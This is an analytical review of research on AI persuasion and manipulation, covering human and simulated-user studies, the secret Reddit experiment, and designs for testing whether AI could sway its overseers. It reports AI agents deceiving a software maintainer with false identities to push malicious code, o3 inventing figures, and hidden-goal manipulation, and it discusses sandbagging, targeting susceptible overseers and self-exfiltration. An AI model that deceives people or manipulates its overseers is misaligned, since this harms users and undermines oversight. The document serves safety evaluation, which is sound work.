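This supports DeepMind's finding that manipulative language is a poor predictor of success, but the test measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A person who moved 20 points away from the AI's goal counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. Some people also change their answer when asked twice, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

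Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. But the models also had the initial rating, which limits how far the final one can move, and this may explain part of their success. Their errors didn't consistently go in one direction, although the paper claims that models underestimate how much people change. GPT-4o predicted an average change of 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

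Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. In that study, an AI with only a hidden harmful objective was nearly as effective as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. A developer who looks only for well-known manipulation techniques could therefore miss an AI that influences people by other means.

### Use in release decisions

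Google has used the DeepMind method in its safety reporting. Akbulut and colleagues say earlier results appeared in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, a public document describing the model, and in a report under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. They explain how to measure manipulation but don't set a score at which Google would delay or restrict a model. An odds ratio would be an awkward basis for such a limit, because rewriting the comparison group's cards could change whether a model exceeds it.

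They also note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI mention manipulation or related risks in model cards and other public documents. These mentions don't establish that a company runs tests with people before each release, or that a bad result would stop a release.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, and an ethical experiment can't reproduce that harm. Before release, developers can observe a model's behaviour much more easily than its consequences, which makes propensity an attractive measure and simulated users a tempting replacement for human participants.

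### Manipulating a simulated user

Akbulut and colleagues generated extra policy conversations in which one language model played the participant. They varied how much the simulated participant knew and how strongly it resisted. Manipulative cues were much more common than in conversations with people:

| Instructions to the model | With people | With simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
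| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | not tested | 1.9% |

The researchers think simulated participants converse differently from real ones, which affects what the model does. But they were also able to give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would see its replies, so the higher rates don't measure the effect of the simulated participant alone. The simulations did reproduce the order of the two conditions, which is useful for testing whether a change in instructions makes manipulation more common, but they would have given a misleading estimate of how often real users encounter it.

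Efficacy is harder to simulate, because a simulated target's beliefs have to change for the same reasons and by the same amount as a person's. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared human targets with three kinds of simulated target. Both human and simulated targets reported their beliefs after each message, so the researchers could compare how beliefs changed during a conversation as well as where they ended up.

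The simplest simulator was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second did the same but was also given a description of how relevant beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one belief affects others. For example, becoming more confident that short videos reduce attention spans might raise the probability that social media makes people stupid. Software split each message into claims, used them to adjust the probabilities, and had a language model write a reply that fitted the new beliefs.

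A deliberately bad persuader easily swayed the two simulators without calculated belief updates. It only repeated a sentence saying that the proposition was true or false, but it moved their beliefs 8 to 10 points further than GPT-5 did on a 100-point scale. In one case, a simulator ended at 3 after GPT-5's arguments and at 92 after the repeated sentence. The Bayesian simulator moved 7 points less for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5.

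The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of persuaders. The researchers compared the repeated sentence with five recent language models, using 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and simulator. The repeated sentence ranked second of six against the ordinary language model, first against the one with extra information about beliefs, and last against the Bayesian simulator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive against the Bayesian simulator than against the other two.

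A developer who relied on the simpler simulators might conclude that a system that repeats itself is more dangerous than one that argues well. However, the researchers didn't test these six persuaders on people, so we can't check the Bayesian ranking against a human one. Testing the repeated sentence on people would also help measure demand effects. The sentence contains no argument, so any movement beyond the control group's would probably come from pressure to agree or from repetition itself.

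The evidence that the Bayesian simulator behaves like a person is mixed. A language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness on average, compared with 80 for real people's conversations and about 64 for those of the other simulators. But in a test of how well the simulators reproduced the belief changes of 76 particular people on one proposition, all three had nearly the same error, between 0.143 and 0.145. The Bayesian simulator's resistance to bad arguments is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict how a real person will respond.

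### A programmed target, then people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at persuading both a programmed target and people. The game had three policy proposals, each of which could affect three things the target might care about. A proposal on AI, for example, could affect safety, the speed of development and public trust.

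The persuader knew all nine effects, while the target knew only some. The researchers designed each game so that the target would initially choose one proposal, switch to the persuader's favourite after learning two particular facts, and choose a third after learning everything. The persuader therefore had to find out what the target knew and wanted, then reveal the right facts and leave out others.

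Random disclosure rarely works in this game. Of the nine facts, two are necessary for success, two prevent it and five make no difference. If a persuader names *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is:

*(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]*

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

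In the first experiment, the target was a program that chose the best proposal given its assigned preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. In some games the persuader could see the target's information and preferences, and in others the persuader had to ask about them. The second experiment used human targets with assigned preferences, and the third used human targets with their own preferences, taken from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

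| Target | Target's knowledge and preferences | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden from persuader | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Visible | 94% | 54% |

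When persuaders had to discover what the target wanted, whether humans or o3 did better depended on the target. Human persuaders clearly beat o3 against the program. In the two comparisons with human targets, o3 did somewhat better, but its lead could be due to chance. When the information was visible, o3 beat human persuaders against all three kinds of target.

Against the program, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders, who asked more questions. Revealing too much hurt persuaders in those games. Human targets volunteered information and could also respond to arguments that the program ignored. In one published conversation about ocean energy, o3 promised a 20% rise in biodiversity and a 2% royalty for local towns. The game had supplied neither figure, and the target had no way to check them.

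Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after seeing the conversations with people. In the second experiment's hidden games, o3 persuaded people 51% of the time but would have persuaded the program 2% of the time. Yet across that experiment, the human targets almost never did worse than the program would have done. When two proposals were equally good, the program always kept its earlier choice, while a person could agree with the persuader without doing worse, so some of o3's success was ordinary cooperation.

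### Assigned preferences and excluded games

Assigning preferences gives researchers a correct answer to judge choices against, and it let Moore and colleagues pay targets $1 for choosing the best proposal. It also requires people to argue from values they don't hold. In 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment, the target's first choice, made before the persuader wrote anything, didn't fit the assigned preferences. These targets hadn't understood or adopted their role, and Moore and colleagues excluded their games.

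The third experiment used people's own preferences, but this didn't solve the problem. The researchers excluded 224 of the 370 completed games because the first choice didn't match the preferences they had inferred from the survey. The mismatches may mean that answers of like, dislike or indifferent are a poor summary of what a person values. Persuaders succeeded more often overall than in the second experiment, but the increase can't be attributed to people having their own preferences, because the participants were different and so many games were excluded.

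The exclusions in the third experiment were also uneven, removing about 75% of completed games with o3 and 49% of those with human persuaders. The choice came before the conversation, so persuasion can't have caused the difference, but the difference suggests that the two groups of targets weren't alike. o3's 94% success rate is based on only 18 games, of which it won 17.

Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with the excluded games restored. In the third experiment, the odds ratio for o3's lead when preferences were visible fell from about 14 to about 4, but the lead remained significant. Its lead when preferences were hidden also became significant, and seeing the target's preferences no longer clearly helped o3. The restored games can include targets who favoured the persuader's proposal from the beginning, which would inflate the success rates, so neither set of results is free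 of problems. In both, o3's failure against the program did not reliably predict how it would do against people.

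## Evidence from outside paid studies

Participants in the manipulation tests didn't know the AI's goal, but they knew they were in a study. Someone who meets a persuader in ordinary life isn't trying to please a researcher or earn a fee, and may have much more to lose. Three cases come closer to that situation, though none measures a persuasive effect as cleanly as the paid studies do: a secret experiment on Reddit, a man's public challenge to strangers to change his mind, and an AI agent's attempt to deceive a software developer.

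### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and publicly award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, measured persuasion by these deltas and summarised the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

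Software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted.

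| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Tailoring replies to guesses about posters' personal details made no detectable difference. Personalised replies did 1 point better than generic ones, but if the three groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points worse to 10 points better. This fits the British surveys of 2025, in which personal information added less than half a point.

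The AI's success rate was three to six times the human one, but each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts, and the human baseline consisted of direct replies from ordinary users who chose which posts to answer, not a randomly assigned group. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users. Its personalised replies did better than 98% of "experts", frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas, so weak human competition can't fully explain the AI's higher success rate.

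Another difference is that the AI could invent a personal history to suit each post, which an honest human commenter can't do. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes the study's planned instructions, which prohibited the model from lying about facts but allowed it to make up a persona with past experiences. He argues that the results might show only that debaters who can fabricate personal stories beat debaters who can't, whether or not they are machines.

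Invented identities were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the AI's comments, which moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that 42.9% of the comments made a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. They didn't measure the comments' success, so it's still unknown whether those with invented identities earned more deltas.

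The rates also don't measure how many people changed their minds because of the AI. A poster who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to a human who made the same point. To measure that, the researchers could have left a random set of posts alone and counted how many of those posters awarded a delta to anyone.

Deleted posts add to the uncertainty. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared and analysed only 478. With groups of equal size, the published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced one, the AI's overall rate would be:

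*70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%*

That is still more than twice the human rate. But the comparison is fair only if the human baseline treated deleted posts the same way, and the researchers don't report whether it did.

### Unaware targets who wanted a debate

The experiment's main advantage over a survey is that the posters didn't know about it, so they couldn't adjust their answers to please the researchers. Nobody paid them to read the replies, either. According to the researchers, no forum user suggested that an AI had written the comments. The posters therefore didn't have the warning that roughly halved the effect of political chatbots in other experiments.

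However, these people had asked strangers to argue with them. The researchers defended the study by describing the forum as an ethical setting because its users want arguments against their views. This also limits what the results show. Someone who posts an opinion for others to challenge is probably easier to persuade than someone who holds the same opinion and does not want to discuss it, and much easier than someone whose job is to be suspicious.

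Posters also give up nothing by awarding a delta. They may award one out of courtesy to someone who has made an effort, or because they feel pressure to concede something in a forum devoted to changing minds. They don't have to say how far their view has moved, and the researchers didn't ask them again later. Some posters may not have been people. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members doubted whether the researchers could tell human posters from other automated accounts.

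### Consent and publication

No poster had agreed to take part. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and its moderators learned of the study only after the researchers had finished collecting data. The CMV Mod Team (2025) says in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that it would have refused permission. The moderators also object that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" originally approved to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics committee again.

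That committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers maintained that revealing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

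Ethics committees sometimes allow studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions: the risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher would ask a school before studying its pupils. She thinks that having the AI pose as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk.

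The principal investigator received a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also said they had permanently stopped using the data. The delta rates therefore come only from a short abstract, with no full paper or open dataset to check them against. They are a reason to think that AI arguments can work on people who don't know they are in a study, but the exact multiple by which the AI outperformed humans deserves little weight.

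### A man who bet that strangers couldn't persuade him

All of the experiments so far restricted persuaders to words. Outside a study, a persuader can also offer money, make threats or keep pestering someone until they give in. In June 2025, one writer tried to include these methods in a test on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. He opened a market on whether the site's users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". He later estimated that he had started with about an 80% chance of holding out.

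A couple of hundred traders joined in. Some argued that "yes" would be more fun or more educational. Others threatened to give the writer bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer publicly refused to give in to bad ratings, and bribes in play money didn't tempt him because he already had plenty. One trader sent him daily messages that alternated between hostile and friendly and used details from his social media. Some of the messages looked AI-generated. The two men eventually met in person.

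On the last day, several traders pledged large donations to charity, and the writer settled the market as "yes". The donations came to about $4,000, though he guessed that half of that might have been given anyway. He gave most of the credit to the persistent trader and also mentioned feeling guilty about disappointing people, so his account doesn't show that the money alone led to his decision.

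It does show how a person can give way without losing an argument. In a simple model, a target agrees when:

*merits of agreeing + payment for agreeing + penalty for refusing > cost of agreeing*

An argument works by changing what the target believes. Payments and threats change the consequences of the target's choice and can work without changing those beliefs. A donation to a good charity was a real benefit of saying "yes", so the writer could take it into account without making a mistake. Checking facts protects people against false claims, but it doesn't help them refuse an honest offer or a credible threat.

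Ethical studies leave most of this out. Researchers can't threaten participants, and if they gave the persuader a large budget, the result would depend on how large it was. A persuasion score therefore covers mainly the first term, and it could understate the influence of an AI system that has money to spend or knows something embarrassing about its target. But a $4,000 bribe is worth the same whoever offers it, so the writer suggests measuring how much persuasion an AI achieves per dollar. Researchers could, for example, give AI and human persuaders equal budgets and compare what they spend on each success, since a skilled persuader should find out what the target wants and so spend less.

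The market also had persuaders on both sides, whereas most paid studies have them on only one. Traders who had bet on "no" answered the offers and threats with their own, and the writer noticed that each side's efforts provoked more from the other.

This is one self-reported case with human persuaders, and it gives no estimate of how persuasive AI is. The writer chose himself as the target, wrote the rules and decided what would count as enough. He admits that he didn't want to be impossible to persuade, because that would have made the exercise pointless. Critics objected that anyone with $4,000 could have bought the result, and that a different person would have reached a different conclusion. Another trader ran an identical market after announcing that he would be much harder to persuade. Settling a play-money market also did the writer no serious harm, so his decision is weak evidence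 of what it would take to get someone to approve a dangerous action.

### An AI agent and a software maintainer

The maintainer of an open-source project had far more reason to refuse. Anyone can propose a change to such a project's code, and the maintainer decides what to accept. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went beyond the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real project. The agent used false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

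A student had warned the maintainer about the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student didn't realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion, but he then checked the code and confirmed that it was malicious. A survey taken halfway through the argument might have recorded him as persuaded. Unlike the quiz takers who had to judge Claude's claims from memory, he could test the claim himself before anyone acted on it.

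The maintainer's position was unusually close to an overseer's, because the maintainer's role was to check other people's work and a mistake could have harmed the project's users. The agent also used deception without being instructed to. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistence with a difficult task.

A single refusal is weak evidence that people in this position are hard to fool, because even a persuader who succeeds nine times in ten will sometimes fail. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident also had no comparison group, such as maintainers who received the same code without pressure, so we can't tell how much the false identities influenced anyone.

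The incident is more informative about how often models attempt such things. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs, about 21% of the 43 in which AISI tested that model. Most of Mythos 5's actions were part of one sustained effort, and not all of them involved trying to persuade someone.

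AISI reviewed the records of all the runs, so these counts don't depend on victims noticing and reporting the deception. Reports from the public would probably miss many successful deceptions. But the rate applies to unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards that the developers normally use, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that the people were real.

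### What each source gives up

| | Reddit experiment | Prediction market | Software maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | Target invited persuasion and set the rules | None |
| Stakes for the target | Publicly admitting a change of view | A promise to try to resist | Security of the project and its users |
| How the target was selected | Posted an opinion for others to challenge | Chose himself | Chosen by the agent |
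| Outcome | Deltas for comments on 478 posts | One decision, self-reported | One refusal, recorded during an investigation |
| Comparison | Comments by ordinary users | None | None |

The maintainer had the most to lose and was the one who refused, but that doesn't establish that high stakes protect people. He also had outside help and something he could inspect, while the Reddit posters were judging opinions and the writer was weighing offers of money. Any of these differences could explain his refusal.

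Researchers might be able to run a better test by getting consent in advance. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking a community whether it would accept a general kind of deception, without giving the details. Researchers could do the same with individuals. Volunteers would agree that an AI might try to mislead them at some point in the next six months, and the researchers would approach a random half and use the other half as a control group.

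This design would still miss everyone who declined to volunteer. Volunteers who remember the agreement may also be more suspicious than usual. Researchers could see whether that suspicion fades by approaching some volunteers after a week and others after several months.

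## From paid volunteers to overseers with reason to resist

A company that lets a new AI system work alongside its employees needs to know whether the system could persuade them to do something dangerous, but almost all the evidence is about people other than such employees. Dassanayake and colleagues propose addressing this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a particular system in a particular setting won't create an unacceptable risk. They focus on the company that develops the system, where employees give the AI tasks, read its output and have permissions it lacks.

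Their most direct line of argument is inability. It holds that the system would fail to manipulate these employees even if it tried its hardest and met no other obstacle. To reach that conclusion from an experiment on volunteers, a company would have to establish that:

- the system did its best in the test and didn't deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging
- it failed, or succeeded very rarely
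- the volunteers were at least as easy to move as the overseers
- the real job offers the system no opportunities that the test left out.

The opposite inference, that an AI that can influence volunteers is a danger to overseers, assumes that overseers are at least as easy to influence. If volunteers are easier to influence, an AI's success with them is only weak evidence that it would succeed with overseers, though its failure would be reassuring. Most published studies report successes, so they can't show that AI is unable to influence overseers. Whether they justify alarm depends on how overseers differ from volunteers.

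As an example of a passing score, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task, across a wide range of realistic settings and human targets. As of July 2025, they knew of no test in which a model used manipulation to pursue a goal such as disabling oversight.

A company might hope to avoid testing its system on people by showing that the system lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as long-term planning or working out what others know and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this a weaker argument because it assumes that the list of required skills is complete. Results from Moore and colleagues' persuasion game also give reason to doubt it, because o3 nearly always failed when it had to discover what the programmed target wanted, but persuaded about half of the people in similar games.

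### How an overseer differs from a volunteer

| | Typical volunteer | Overseer | Likely effect on the overseer | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Often none | Knows in general that the AI may mislead | Harder to move | Volunteers, and staff in email tests |
| Knowledge | Mixed | Expert, but may know less than the AI about the item under review | Either way | Mostly correlations |
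| Stakes | Little or nothing | Reputation, job and harm to others, but refusing also has a cost | Usually harder | Small sums only |
| Checking claims | Little time, sometimes forbidden | Allowed but slow | Harder, if they check | Feedback after quiz questions |
| Length of contact | Minutes | Months | Easier after good service, harder after visible errors | A few conversations |
| Who decides | One person | Often several | Harder, if they judge separately | None of the persuasion experiments above |
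| Request | Move a slider, sign, give a small sum | Approve an action | Depends on how routine it looks | Staff in email tests |

The email tests concern phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) analysed a 15-month exercise in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. People, not AI, designed the emails, and clicking a link is a much smaller lapse than approving a dangerous action. But the targets were at work and had not been recruited for a persuasion study.

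The company had told its staff that it ran such exercises, a general warning like the one an overseer has. Employees still clicked on 5.67% of the emails. Notices attached to suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw no notices clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times in the group with short notices and 1,289 in the group with detailed ones. Warnings also weakened political chatbots in the experiments described earlier. But an overseer usually knows only that the AI might mislead at some point, not which message to distrust.

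There is little evidence that expertise protects people from AI persuasion, although it should help them notice false claims. Fan and colleagues found no clear link between participants' expertise in AI and whether an AI persuaded them (odds ratio 0.90, 95% range 0.67 to 1.20). That range is consistent with moderate protection or none, and few participants are likely to have had an overseer's training. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that highly technical work can also make deception harder to catch. Even an expert may lack information that the AI has about code it has just written.

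Training staff to spot deception has had disappointing results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees assigned to receive training whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none. But more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, so the result is a poor guide to how much serious preparation could help a small group of reviewers.

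High stakes should make an overseer more careful, as small payments did in the film quiz. But an overseer also pays for refusing, through delays, extra work or friction with colleagues, whereas a volunteer can usually disagree for free. A simple model has the overseer approve when:

*perceived chance of harm × loss if harm occurs < cost of refusing*

Suppose refusing costs £100 and a harmful approval would cost £10,000. The overseer approves if they think the chance of harm is below 1%. If the loss rises to £100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. But as with the quiz payments, higher stakes don't help if the AI has convinced the overseer that there is no risk.

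Checking facts could break that false confidence. Volunteers in the 2026 British experiments judged accuracy poorly from the conversation alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the volunteers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer can look things up, and the software maintainer refused the malicious code after someone had examined it. But a company that uses AI to get through more work than its staff could read won't have people check every claim. Anthropic recreated this problem in an evaluation where participants made business decisions from more material than they could absorb without an AI model's help, while the model tried to steer them. Their task was close to an overseer's, though the decisions were fictional.

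Long contact can make a persuader more dangerous. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant gave correct advice on four questions, and participants learned each time that it had been right. On the fifth question, it argued against the participant's answer. When it argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of participants, compared with 71% for an assistant that had been right only half the time. The two groups had only 24 and 21 people, and participants felt unsure about the question, so about 40% might have switched by chance. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance on the AI tended to start high and fall after visible errors, so a good record may do more to preserve trust than to build it.

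Five short conversations are still very different from months of daily work. *Talk2AI* (2026) goes somewhat further, with a dataset of 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves. It should help researchers study how persuasion and trust change between sessions, but its participants weren't supervising the AI.

How much a second approval helps depends on whether the reviewers judge independently. If a persuader fools each reviewer 10% of the time, it fools two independent reviewers only 1% of the time. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 10%. Colleagues can also help by reporting suspicious messages. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails they received, which was more than they clicked on. But a colleague who has been persuaded could help the persuader instead, and Dassanayake and colleagues worry about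 employees who become sincere advocates for the AI.

Finally, the results depend on what people are asked to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that attitudes and actions didn't move together. An overseer may approve something harmful without changing any opinion, because it looks like the last hundred items. In Ho and colleagues' study, 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy, a far larger difference than training made.

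### Why volunteers could mislead in both directions

There are strong reasons to think volunteer studies exaggerate the danger of any single conversation. Volunteers are paid to read the argument and lose little or nothing by agreeing with it. An overseer can ignore a message, postpone a decision or ask why the AI favors a particular answer so strongly. People who dislike arguing with machines can avoid a persuasion study, but some of them may work as overseers.

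The case that these studies understate the danger is equally serious. The conversations are short and leave out bribes and threats, which Dassanayake and colleagues count as a separate kind of manipulation. They expect that a small fraction of ambitious employees might compromise security for a large enough personal gain. A company would learn nothing about those few people from a study of average attitudes.

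Experiments also assign targets at random, while a real system could choose whom to approach and when. In an invented company with 100 overseers, a persuader has a 1% chance with 95 of them and a 21% chance with the other five. The average is 2%:

*(95 × 1% + 5 × 21%) ÷ 100 = 2%*

A persuader that could identify the five would have a 21% chance on its first attempt, about ten times what the average suggests.

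Identifying the people most likely to give in may be difficult. Personal information did little to help the AI persuaders described earlier, but those studies used it to tailor arguments, not to choose targets. In more relevant research on phishing, Ho and colleagues found that avoiding one simulated attack didn't strongly predict avoiding later ones, which suggests that past behaviour is an imperfect guide to who will give in next. Timing and the choice of request might matter more, given how much click rates varied between emails.

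Volunteer studies could therefore overstate how much an ordinary conversation would influence an ordinary overseer, and still understate what a system could achieve with the person, moment and request most favourable to it.

### When one success is enough

In an election, persuading 2% of voters matters only if the result is close. In oversight, one approval may be enough to cause serious harm, so a low average success rate can still mean a high risk. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

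*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give:

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%*

A test with no successes at all also leaves more risk than it seems to. Suppose that an AI fails in all 300 trials. The highest success rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce 300 failures in a row 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%*

When a test records no successes, a common shortcut for estimating the highest plausible success rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 1% for 300 trials. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At 1%, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. So a company could report no successes in 300 trials of a system that would probably succeed at least once in its first 100 real attempts.

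Meeting Dassanayake and colleagues' example standard takes many more trials. To have 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 4,600 trials without a single success, for each task:

*0.999ⁿ = 0.01, so n ≈ 4,600*

That is feasible for a survey of online volunteers, since the 2026 attitude experiments collected more than three times as many conversations. It is hardly feasible with trained reviewers, who are few and expensive. Even a system that succeeds 0.1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

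Dassanayake and colleagues also give an example of an overall safety target, which is that the chance of a model copying itself out of the company should be no more than one in a million per year. If a system made 100 attempts a year, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 300 million trials without a success, so no experiment on people could show that a system meets such a target by counting how many attempts succeed.

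All these calculations assume that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chance of success in the next. They also assume that every attempt has the same chance, which is false if some people are much easier to persuade than others. In an extreme case, 2% of overseers always give in and 98% never do. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen overseer then have only a 2% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. One attempt on each of 50 overseers chosen randomly from a large pool again has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

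The phishing studies allow a rough check of the simple formula with real staff, and it slightly overestimated the risk in both. In Lain and colleagues' study, independent clicks at a uniform rate of 5.67% would have caught 37% of employees at least once in eight emails, but the actual figure was 32%. About 10% clicked on two or more emails, compared with a predicted 7%, so some people were more susceptible than others. In Ho and colleagues' study, the published rates average about 12.7% per email, which would have caught about 64% of employees over the eight months. The actual figure was 56%, up from 9.7% after the first month.

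An AI's repeated attempts might be even less independent of one another than the emails in these exercises, which differed and usually reached employees weeks or months apart. An overseer who catches an AI in a lie could warn everyone, and the company could stop using the system, which would end the attempts. But a system that learned from undetected failures could become more likely to succeed each time. Researchers would have to observe a series of attempts on the same overseers to find out which effect is stronger.

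### A test with professional reviewers

Dassanayake and colleagues describe a template for such a test. An employee works on an ordinary task with an AI assistant, while the AI has a separate goal that it can achieve only if the employee takes a particular action, such as running a command. The action must have realistic consequences and seem neither harmless nor unthinkable. The employee must not know the AI's goal.

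A study based on this template could hire people who already review code, payments or safety reports for a living. They would spend several weeks approving or rejecting an AI assistant's work in a simulated company. Most items would be sound, but a few would break the company's written rules in ways that a careful reviewer could discover. Nothing they approved would affect a real system. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of two stakes, and to one of three conditions for the harmful items:

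| Condition | Small loss for a harmful approval | Large loss for a harmful approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI tries to win approval | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Expert human tries to win approval | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Plain description, no persuasion | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Reviewers would first earn a bonus and then lose part of it for each harmful item they approved, perhaps £5 in the low-stakes groups and £200 in the others. Losing earned money is a better stand-in for a professional loss than losing a windfall. There would also have to be a penalty for wrongly rejecting a sound item, because otherwise the best strategy would be to reject everything.

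The plain descriptions would show how often reviewers miss a problem without any persuasion. At each stake:

*effect of persuasion = harmful approvals with a persuader − harmful approvals with a plain description*

Everyone would be allowed to check claims by running the code, searching the web or asking a colleague, though each check would take time. Recording these checks would show whether persuaders succeed because their claims hold up or because they discourage people from checking. The human persuaders could be specialists whom companies hire to test their security by deceiving staff. Like the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, they would receive bonuses for success and time to prepare. They would also get the same information about the reviewers as the AI. Some conversations should limit the AI to human speed and length, since those limits erased its lead over coached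 debaters.

The study would need about 430 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful approvals from 10% in one group to 5% in the other. With four attempts per reviewer, that is about 110 people per group, or more if the same few reviewers kept giving in. Testing whether stakes change the effect of persuasion itself would take a larger sample. The researchers should also publish how many reviewers ever gave in and after how many attempts, because an average would not show either.

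Reviewers would have to agree in advance that someone might try to deceive them during the study, without learning when or how. This warning could make the test less realistic, because people who know they are in a manipulation study become harder to persuade, according to evidence cited by Dassanayake and colleagues. Spreading the attempts over several weeks of ordinary work might reduce the problem.

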